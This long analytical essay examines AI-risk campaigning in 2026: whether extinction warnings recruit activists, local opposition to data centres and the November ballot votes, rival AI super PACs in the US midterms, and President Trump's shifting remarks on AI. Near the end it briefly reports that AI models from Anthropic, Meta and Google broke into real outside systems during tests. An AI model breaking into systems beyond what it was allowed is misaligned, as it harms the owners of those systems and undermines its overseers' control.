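Critics of extinction warnings provide some of the best evidence that the warnings recruit a few people. In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues say of the AI safety community, "We were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger." They regard its members as unusual and don't expect most of the public to react the same way. That is a good reason not to expect a mass movement, but by their own account the warnings have already produced a committed minority. The tens of thousands of people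 who signed up to PauseAI's British campaign in September 2026 also suggest that the warnings recruit people, though signing up takes little commitment and most of them may never do anything more.

Neither example shows how many activists a different message would have produced. People who joined because of an extinction warning are easier to find than people who heard the same warning and lost interest, or who would have joined a campaign about jobs.

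The Seismic Foundation has tried to identify receptive people in advance. It asked people in five countries to place themselves between opposing statements on 15 questions, and used a statistical program to sort them into 20 groups with similar answers. Seismic chose five groups whose members were more inclined to take civic action and also more worried about AI or more exposed to it at work. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two of these groups.

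One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", has an estimated 20.2 million members across the five countries. They are mostly well-educated office workers who use AI a lot, go to protests far more than average, and are twice as likely as others to think AI could soon do almost all of their job. The other group, the "World Guardians", has an estimated 31.2 million members. They are older, richer and socially progressive, and they sign petitions and vote at high rates. They worry less about their own jobs than about society, and 60 per cent think there is too little regulation of AI.

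Together the two groups make up roughly a tenth of adults in those countries, far more than the few who would give up their evenings to a cause, but campaigners could look for such people within them. World Guardians seem the more likely audience for an extinction warning, since Trippenbach and colleagues describe them as adding AI to the global dangers they already worry about. But a separate survey tested the 18 messages and reported results by age, sex and vote, so campaigners can't tell from it which message would work best on either group.

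### A trial that could settle it

A better trial would randomly assign people to read an AI warning about extinction, jobs or children, or a text unrelated to AI. The texts would be the same length, come from the same organisation and end with the same invitation to get involved. Researchers would count signatures on the day, people who came to a meeting within a month and people still volunteering after six months. They would also need to count the people each message put off, since gaining five volunteers may not be worth it if the same text turns 50 others against the cause.

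The researchers should also record which policies the recruits work for, because a volunteer who pushes for safety tests is more useful to AI-risk campaigners than one who wants only parental controls. A parent who joins because of chatbots may want age limits and nothing else. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns on everyday harms will lead to broader measures, such as safety tests before release and independent audits, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They accept that such campaigns could go no further than something like parental controls.

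Climate campaigners have run a similar trial. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion to advertise local climate talks to more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Users saw either a polite request or an urgent instruction to come, with different pictures, and the researchers counted clicks on the link. The instruction worked better, especially with a picture of the effects of climate change. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* notes that earlier focus groups had suggested otherwise. This is a reason for caution about the test of 18 messages, which relied on what people said they found compelling. But clicking on a link takes much less commitment than attending a talk or volunteering for six months.

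A trial of AI warnings could be much smaller. If the true rates were one volunteer per 1,000 readers for a warning about jobs and five per 1,000 for a warning about extinction, a trial with about 3,000 readers per message would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the extinction warning produced only two volunteers per 1,000, the trial would need more than 20,000 readers per message. Social Change Lab budgeted between $4 and $8 per participant. At that rate, recruiting 12,000 people to test three messages and a neutral text would cost between $50,000 and $100,000, plus the cost of tracking them for six months.

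## Local opposition to data centres

In the British petition trial, people were most willing to act on AI's harm to the environment. The largest AI-related movement in the United States is also mostly about environmental harm. Its members want to stop companies from building data centres near their homes. A data centre is a building full of computer servers, and the biggest ones for AI can use as much electricity as a large city. Few opponents give AI itself as their reason, let alone the risk of human extinction.

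### The size of the movement

Most figures on the movement come from Data Center Watch, a project of the consulting firm 10a Labs, which advises clients on political risks to data centres. The project's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* (2025) counted 188 opposition groups in the United States. There were 396 by the end of that year, according to Fortune (2026), and by March 2026 Data Center Watch (2026) had found 833 in 49 states. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the next quarter's count was 843, with Hawaii still the only state without a group. Either growth had slowed sharply or Data Center Watch had already found most of the groups.

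Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) estimates that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. In the next three months, it blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion. Together, these projects are worth more than a quarter of the $725 billion that the largest US technology companies planned to invest in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The comparison is rough, because companies spread the cost of a large project over several years and a delayed project may still go ahead. The estimates also come from a firm that sells advice about opposition, which gives it an incentive to report high figures.

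Another firm, Relae, counts only the projects that opposition stopped. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, worth $64 billion, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and used zoning bans to stop four. The developers of the other five withdrew.

Most Americans share this opposition. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports a telephone survey from March 2026 in which 71 per cent of respondents opposed a local data centre for AI and 27 per cent favoured one. Strong opponents made up 48 per cent of all respondents. Only 53 per cent opposed a local nuclear power plant. Majorities of both parties opposed data centres, with 75 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans against them. Other polls have found 59 and 76 per cent opposed.

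### From a proposal to a vote in Port Washington

Vantage Data Centers proposed a large data-centre campus in Port Washington, a small city near Milwaukee, Wisconsin. President Trump supports the project. Local activists wanted a referendum to restrict data centres, and Wisconsin law helped them. If enough residents sign a petition proposing an ordinance, the city must either adopt it or put it to a vote. The petition needs signatures equal to 15 per cent of the number of people who voted in the city's last election for governor, so 900 are enough where 6,000 people voted.

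City officials did not want the referendum. When several business groups sued, warning of a "dangerous precedent", the officials replied that they largely agreed but had no choice, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). A judge let the vote go ahead but warned that a court could later invalidate the result.

The measure passed by about two to one in April 2026. It restricts future data centres, so the residents' victory did not stop the Vantage campus (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*).

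Voters in Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, went further that November. They removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion data centre that Meta plans to build there, and approved an outright ban on data centres, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta's data centre could draw 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the average use of a million American homes.

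### The ballot measures of November 2026

In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local measures for the whole year. On 3 November alone there were 41, and the industry lost 40. Ohio had 21 of them and Illinois seven. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, describes most of the kinds:

| Kind of measure | Where it was on the ballot | Result |
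|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Piqua and four other Ohio communities, among others | Passed |
| Ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts | Four Ohio communities | Passed |
| Ban written into the city charter | Edgewater, Florida | Passed |
| Voter approval for any development costing over $450 million | One community in Wisconsin | Passed |
| Permission to build in a particular area | One community in Nevada | Failed |
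| Advisory question in favour of data centres | One community in New Jersey, and some in Illinois | Failed |
| Extra review of industrial projects, including data centres | Harwood, North Dakota | Failed |

The votes took place in ten states. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) lists nine states where the industry lost, and the industry's only win, in Harwood, was in the tenth. The number of measures depends on which ones are counted. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* gives 45. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Redbud Consulting, 2026) includes only questions specifically about data centres, which could exclude Harwood's.

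Mahoney reports that 77 per cent of voters across all the measures sided against data centres. This figure gives more weight to large communities and could hide a few close results.

The 40 wins are not a fair sample of American towns, because citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and people rarely do that unless they are angry. But 77 per cent is close to what national polls have found. Some of the votes were also only advisory, so they did not legally bind the council.

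In these places, a small group of activists got a question onto the ballot, and a large majority then agreed with them. Opponents of data centres mostly needed enough committed people to make the majority's opinion count, whereas the gun lobby needed committed voters to defeat a majority.

### Why a town can refuse what a country cannot pause

According to Olson's theory, people organise when each has a lot at stake. Suppose a data centre would lower the value of 200 nearby houses by $15,000 each. If one owner's campaigning raises the chance of refusal by five percentage points, that campaigning is worth $750 to that owner alone. In the earlier invented example of a national rule, a dollar of lobbying was worth a ten-thousandth of a cent to an ordinary citizen.

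Local opposition also needs few people. Three hundred people at a council meeting in a city of 20,000 are 1.5 per cent of the population. The same share of the United States would be about five million people, while PauseAI's largest rally drew about a thousand. Councillors live among these voters, and after Piqua they know that they can lose their jobs over a data centre.

| | Refusing a local data centre | Pausing the most advanced AI |
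|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Neighbours, who can see the site | Possibly everyone, at an unknown date |
| What supporters ask for | No building here | A halt to certain kinds of AI development, with rules on what counts and when it ends |
| Who can agree to it | A council, a zoning board or local voters | Several governments, or every leading company |
| What happens if others carry on | The town still gets what it wanted | Rivals may build the dangerous system anyway |
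| How supporters know it worked | Nobody builds on the site | Inspectors would have to check computing centres in several countries |

The difference in the fourth row is probably the most important. Local campaigners don't need a treaty or to predict what the rest of the world will do, because a town that blocks a data centre has won even if the company then applies in the next town. A country that pauses AI development alone may give up its lead and be no safer, which is why Stop the AI Race asks companies to promise to pause on the condition that their rivals do too.

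Opponents of a data centre are also usually defending the status quo, which is an advantage, as Baumgartner and colleagues found in Washington. Opponents lose this advantage once a developer has its permits. Developers have begun to challenge refusals, with some success, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026).

Concern for one's own neighbourhood can't explain all of this opposition. Only 8 per cent of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, Fortune reports. Some of the rest may live near a proposed site, but most are probably reacting to what they have heard from elsewhere. Some local governments also react to events elsewhere. Harpersville, Alabama, had received no proposal but adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighbouring communities, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026*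 (2026). Independence County, Arkansas, which had no specific proposal either, imposed a moratorium until 2031.

These pre-emptive refusals make it harder for companies to move a project to the next town. Legislators in 14 states also proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first. In September the governor of Texas told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres, Stanciuc reports.

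### Would lower bills and quieter fans end the opposition?

One view is that residents oppose data centres because of electricity bills, water and noise, and will stop once companies deal with those problems. In a follow-up survey in April, Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. Sixteen per cent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about the local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share about costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI.

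The industry has an answer to each practical complaint. Data centres bring jobs, which 55 per cent of supporters in the same survey gave as a reason, and tax revenue, which 13 per cent mentioned. Tax revenue is probably the better long-term argument, because a data centre employs far fewer people after construction than during it. Operators have promoted closed-loop cooling, which reuses water, though critics reply that very large sites can still strain local supplies.

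Residents fear that their electricity bills will rise to pay for new power lines and substations. Fortune quotes one as saying of the cost, "It doesn't go to the developer." Companies can offer to build their own power supply, and states can make them pay for grid upgrades. But a private gas plant next to a data centre may attract new opponents, TechSpot notes.

Easing people's worries about energy might change few minds about data centres. Gallup found that 73 per cent of people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy opposed a local data centre, but so did 65 per cent of those who didn't. The gap was much larger for the environment, with 78 per cent of worried people opposed, compared with 52 per cent of the rest. These correlations don't establish how much easing a worry would reduce opposition. Some opponents may also stop going to meetings once a company has dealt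 with the worst problems, even if they still dislike data centres.

The restrictions suggest that some towns are more open to data centres than others. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months so that officials could write land-use rules and environmental standards, which implies that it may accept data centres on the right terms, whereas a permanent ban does not imply this. Some residents also object to having had no say, which a discount on electricity does not address. Mahoney traces much of the movement to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution and lack of public oversight at Elon Musk's xAI site, and connects it to an older demand by Black environmental activists for a real part in such decisions.

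Winning may break up local groups faster than any concession would, because once a town has banned data centres, its campaigners have little reason to keep meeting unless they take up the cause elsewhere, as some intend to. In Monterey Park, California, early results in June pointed to an easy win for a permanent ban, and the organisers hoped other cities would copy it, according to *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026).

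### Are the residents allies for AI-risk campaigners?

AI-risk campaigners sometimes see these residents as natural supporters, since both want AI companies to slow down. So far, though, the residents have allied mostly with other movements. Data Center Watch says the national voices joining local groups focus on energy, water, land use and people's bills. The Climate Emergency Fund, which also helps fund Social Change Lab's research, has put half its money towards local groups, according to BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled* (2026).

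That money does not make the movement astroturf, because people in hundreds of places had organised before the fund's leaders appealed for donations in October. President Trump has called the opposition a "China PR thing", but experts told PolitiFact that this was exaggerated.

A few campaigns combine the two causes. The London protesters of December 2026 demanded both AI regulation and a halt to data centre expansion, and climate groups support Irreplaceable's call for a freeze on AI development. But these are national campaigns, so they are weak evidence that people in a town like Piqua would campaign for safety tests for AI models.

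There is more reason to think that the fight over data centres has made people more sceptical of AI in general. Weigel (2026) argues in *The year tech started losing* that this has happened in both parties, and sees anger about AI-powered licence-plate cameras as an offshoot of the same revolt. He is a political reporter giving his own view, and people who already distrusted AI may have been the first to oppose data centres. If he is right, though, residents who never joined a campaign about extinction might still support strict rules on AI companies when someone else proposes them.

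The two groups' interests overlap most on computing power. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned US capacity. A 6,400-megawatt site, intended mostly for Anthropic, is under construction in Texas. If enough states refused such projects, training the most advanced models would probably become slower and more expensive, which is part of what PauseAI wants.

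But a moratorium on data centres blocks those that would store hospital records as well as those that would be used for dangerous training runs. A company short of computing power could prioritise its most advanced models and cut back elsewhere, or it could build abroad. Campaigners who want compulsory tests or audits gain even less, because a town council can refuse planning permission but has no power to inspect an AI model. They would have to persuade the same residents to lobby their state legislators and members of Congress on a second, less familiar issue.

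## The 2026 US midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, the day of the data-centre votes, Americans also elected a new Congress. Groups on both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent tens of millions of dollars on the congressional races. Democrats won both houses. Most of the candidates whom the AI industry's main network backed in competitive races lost, mostly because of the national swing to the Democrats. Public First, the network's chief rival, nonetheless called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Hardly any of the campaign was about human extinction.

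### The rival spenders

Most of the money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The network has one super PAC that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans.

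Leading the Future took its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish critics and reward friends in both parties (Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Such a super PAC doesn't have to attack many candidates, because politicians who see it end one career may avoid the subject for fear of the same treatment.

Public First started a few months later to counter this threat. It too has an arm for each party, each run by a former member of Congress from that party. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own.

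Two smaller groups attacked candidates they saw as close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from technology workers and from unions of teachers and professors, and says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". A veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign helps lead the other group, Tomorrow Together. Gage calls both groups populists because they object mainly to who controls AI, so their victories do not necessarily help people who fear human extinction from AI.

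### Reconciling the figures

Public First says it spent more than $63 million. But Gage, using a tracker run by the publication Transformer, counts only $44.4 million in spending by all the pro-regulation super PACs combined, up to 6 November. The industry's side spent $27.9 million by the same count.

Both totals for the pro-regulation side can be right, because the tracker counts only what super PACs report spending for or against particular candidates. Public First Action is a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors or its spending, as Koltai (2026) explains in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. It can also pay for things the tracker does not count, such as advertisements about AI policy that do not tell anyone how to vote. Anthropic gave its money on the condition that none of it go towards elections. The two totals differ by at least $19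 million, and the true gap is larger because the lower total includes other groups. Anthropic's $40 million could easily account for the gap.

Even with the condition on its use, Anthropic's gift can free other donors' money for elections. Suppose a group has $40 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company gives it $20 million for education alone, the group can move the $20 million it had set aside for education to elections. This doubles its election spending without using any of the company's money for it.

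Spending figures for the industry's side also conflict. Koltai puts Leading the Future's funding at $125 million, and Stan reports that it finished with just over $20 million, which would mean it spent more than $100 million, nearly four times the tracker's figure. The $125 million may include promised money. The three $25 million gifts add up to $75 million, and Koltai found that the network had paid out about $52 million, which would leave $23 million. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that Brockman also withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt by OpenAI staff.

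Supporters of regulation spent about $8 on candidates for every $5 the industry spent. They spent more partly because one of their largest donors is itself an AI company. Olson's theory predicts that the industry would spend more.

### The race that Alex Bores lost

The networks' biggest fight was over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan, where Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was a candidate. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries nationwide, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores.

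Stan gives a slightly higher total, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) also counts other groups and puts the total at $27 million.

Bores's opponents warned in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", WYSU (2026) reported. They also brought up Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted fraudster whose super PAC had spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022. "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" they asked in one advertisement, according to News Times (2026). Even Bores's opponents evidently thought that voters cared about AI safety and children.

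Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres. The industry had spent $8 million to stop Bores, and Public First had spent even more on the race, although both candidates supported the law. Encode AI reproduces a press report in which Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to back Bores.

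Nathan Calvin, who lobbied for SB 1047 and now works for the youth group Encode, thinks the attacks helped Bores. In *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before they began and came within a few thousand votes of winning. A backlash may have helped Bores, but Public First was also spending $15 million on his behalf, which would help most candidates. Calvin also has an interest in showing that industry attacks fail.

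Leading the Future wanted to frighten other legislators, but the result gave them little reason for fear, since the author of an AI law lost to another of its sponsors. On the same day in Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won his state senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill.

The industry then became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. By then, some Democratic campaigns were attacking opponents for accepting AI money. A threat to spend against a candidate loses its force if the candidate can campaign on that spending. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

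### The results by party

Public First backed the winner in 10 of 17 congressional races in November. Gage names nine of its candidates and four whom Leading the Future supported outside safe seats:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 won, none lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future | 1 won, none lost | None won, 3 lost |

All five Democrats won, whichever network supported them, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than their views on AI did. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks supported opposing candidates, the industry-backed Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat the Republican backed by Public First.

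Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, which Public First had not planned for. By July it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, according to the newsletter Citation Needed's tracker. It wanted allies in both parties, which is sensible for a group that hopes to pass a law whichever party is in charge. In a good year for Republicans, the Republicans it backed would probably have looked more successful than the Democrats it backed.

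The 10 wins are also hard to interpret without knowing how competitive each race was. One of the winners was Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI bills, who won a seat in heavily Democratic San Francisco. Easy races also raised the cryptocurrency network's success rate. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, as White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. It could then advertise an overall success rate of about 92 per cent.

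Public First also spent some of its money on primaries, months before November. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists $960,000 for Rhett Marques of Alabama and $263,000 for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Marques lost the general election and Ricketts won, but neither result is much evidence of the money's effect. Colorado's 8th district is a better example for Public First, because it spent $600,000 against the sitting Republican, who lost. But many other sitting Republicans lost that night without Public First spending against them.

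Leading the Future's biggest defeat was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat. Estimates of the network's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Andrews had called Graham "Data Center Darline". The network also lost House races in Montana and North Carolina.

### Eleven wins out of eleven

The two anti-industry groups have the best record. All six candidates whom Tomorrow Together opposed lost, as did all five whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so the total is ten candidates, nine of them Republicans.

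Suppose each of the nine Republicans had an 80 per cent chance of losing anyway. If their races were independent, all nine would lose only about 13 per cent of the time. But in a wave election the races are not independent, because the same national mood hurts every Republican. In the extreme case, where the nine either all win or all lose, the chance that all nine lose is 80 per cent. The groups could also choose their targets after seeing polls, and a group that wants a good record will choose candidates who look likely to lose.

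The tenth target was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. A swing to the Democrats can't explain why he lost, so his defeat is the best sign that Guardrails Alliance had some influence of its own. But it is only one race, and Gomez may have had other problems. Some Democrats had objected to the group opposing members of their party, warning that this could elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

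Sherrod Brown beat Husted by about five points in Ohio's Senate race after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio". Cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million trying to help Husted win. In August, a memo from the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee reportedly described data centres as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" (Lundry (2026), *Data Center Doldrums*). Republican strategists had no motive to invent this, so the issue probably hurt him.

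### What the advertisements talked about

None of the advertisements quoted in these accounts led with extinction, and many did not mention AI at all. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs also supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. NBC News reported that early advertisements from both networks dealt with subjects such as immigration enforcement and health care.

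The Bores race came closest to a debate about AI risk. A Public First advertisement said that Bores, as a computer engineer, "saw how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and wrote a law with "real safeguards", but the advertisement did not specify the danger.

Candidates' own advertisements mentioned technology more often. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with Democratic messages about holding technology companies to account, and only two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The most common themes were the cost of living, data centres and corruption. A few candidates warned of AI's dangers or called for a pause on data centres. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, so it has a reason to exaggerate the trend, but its examples are easy to check.

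Campaigns usually test messages before spending money on them. If extinction warnings had won over the average swing voter, some of those 136 campaigns would probably have found out and used them. Their choices match the results of the message tests on the American and British public, in which extinction came last. But candidates need votes on election day and have no reason to care whether a message produces a few dedicated volunteers.

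### The 56 per cent in the exit poll

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took this to mean that the election was about data centres. Lundry, who tracks polls on the subject, thinks the election was about affordability and that data centres were the part of that issue people could see and vote against.

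| Issue | Crucial or major factor in the vote |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90 per cent |
| Cost of living | 89 per cent |
| War in Iran | 74 per cent |
| Immigration enforcement | 73 per cent |
| AI and data centres | 56 per cent |

Respondents to the poll could call every issue important, and most did, but only 23 per cent described AI and data centres as crucial. The question also combined the two, so the results can't distinguish fear of superintelligence from fear of a higher electricity bill.

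An experiment that Lundry describes suggests that the question's wording accounts for much of the 56 per cent. In a survey paid for by OpenAI, the polling firm TrueDot.ai randomly split nearly 2,000 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. With this format, the share who said "a lot" or "some" fell to 33 per cent. In the same survey, 3 per cent named data centres as their most important issue.

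OpenAI stood to benefit from a low number, but random assignment makes the difference between the halves hard to dismiss. Cygnal, the firm that found AI last among the things that drove votes, also found that voters wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies.

CBS's exit poll gives the clearest evidence on whether opinions about data centres led voters to switch parties. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their community, and they still voted overwhelmingly Republican, so few of them seem to have crossed party lines over the issue.

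### Did AI-risk campaigners win?

Supporters of AI regulation made some gains. The new Congress will include Wiener, who has more experience writing AI safety law than almost any other legislator in the country. Lasher, who won the New York primary, supported the RAISE Act. The industry also failed in its main aim, which was to make supporting regulation look like it would end a legislator's career. That may be the most valuable gain, because legislators who had been afraid to sponsor a bill can now point to colleagues whose careers continued.

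But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results, even though they work for the Center for AI Safety and would have good reason to claim a victory. So it would be wrong to say that the campaigners decided who controls Congress, or that voters endorsed their view of AI.

A better test would compare similar candidates of the same party in similar districts, some backed by AI money and some not. If Democrats backed by Public First had outperformed other Democrats by two or three points, that would be good evidence of its influence, which counting winners can't provide.

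### A committed minority or a rival interest?

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic's and OpenAI's money, without distinguishing between them, in a total of more than $180 million from a handful of companies and rich individuals. It argues that such spending drowns out ordinary voters. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the researcher Molly White said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Anthropic said it spent the money because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily.

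Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic has since added $20 million to its original $20 million, so it has supplied about two-fifths of the roughly $100 million the group is known to have received. Most of the other donors are secret. One of the group's leaders said they include employees of OpenAI and Google, according to a press report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, but outsiders can't tell how many there are.

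Some individual donors seem to act from conviction. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because he feared a rich industry would scare politicians into silence. He has given to both parties. OpenAI employees who fund campaigns to regulate OpenAI are acting against their own financial interests as shareholders, which is stronger evidence of conviction than Anthropic can offer. Anthropic may sincerely fear catastrophe, but rules on the most powerful models could also help it against less careful rivals, and either motive could explain its donations.

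The two motives would conflict over a demand that Anthropic disliked. PauseAI wants a moratorium that would stop Anthropic's main business, and its members have no commercial reason to soften that demand. Public First asks for binding rules on the leading companies, which Anthropic can support while it continues to build AI. Nobody yet knows whether Public First would keep this position, as a committed minority would, if Anthropic, its largest known donor, stopped supporting it.

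Public First is therefore better described as a rival interest group, some of whose donors belong to a committed minority. It competes by spending money, as its opponents do, and has not shown that it can deliver a bloc of voters. In Wilson's scheme, AI regulation has moved some way from entrepreneurial politics towards interest-group politics, in which two organised sides bargain. AI-risk campaigners are better funded as a result, but they also depend on a company they are trying to regulate.

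### President Trump's change of tone

President Trump's statements on AI risk shifted slightly during the campaign. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

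Of the possible explanations for this, the influence of AI-risk campaigners has the weakest support. Trump made his "hoax" remark five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn wide attention to their warnings. Curi reports that later that month his allies began a new round of attacks on Anthropic and on safety advocates with ties to effective altruism. The campaigners may still have influenced him indirectly, through the advisers and legislators they had briefed, but they are not known to have written drafts for him as RAND staff did for President Biden's order.

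The year's security incidents are a more likely cause. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. Trump knew or could have known of these when he spoke of a hoax, which weakens this explanation, but his officials had taken the danger seriously for longer. According to another press report that Encode AI reproduces, the White House was considering an order earlier in 2026 that would require government testing of new models before release, and it was meeting companies about the cybersecurity threat from Anthropic's Mythos and other models. The economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea of required testing to the approval of new drugs. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the task force also suggests that the government saw AI mainly as a security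 problem.

Talks with China fit the sequence. In September the two governments agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence", and the task force took the same term for its name. Trump had consistently objected to AI rules because China would not follow them. If both countries accept the same limits, he can support them without giving up that argument. Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details.

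Fear of voters probably contributed too. Governors of both parties were becoming more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser quoted by Mills, saw this in Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, though he had not seen their private polls. Two days after the vote, Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer argued that the Republicans had lost ground on AI safety and had to win the issue back by 2028 (Spicer, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, 2026). Trump's harder line on 19 November could mean that electoral pressure had eased after the vote. It could equally reflect his audience that day, since American presidents often resist rules that foreign governments might help to write.

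The incidents and the talks with China explain most of what Trump did, and electoral fear helps explain why he changed his tone when he did. He could have acted for all of these reasons without believing that AI could kill everyone. A task force and a willingness to accept some guardrails are much less than AI-risk campaigners want, and by early December he had not asked Congress for a law letting the government keep a dangerous model off the market.
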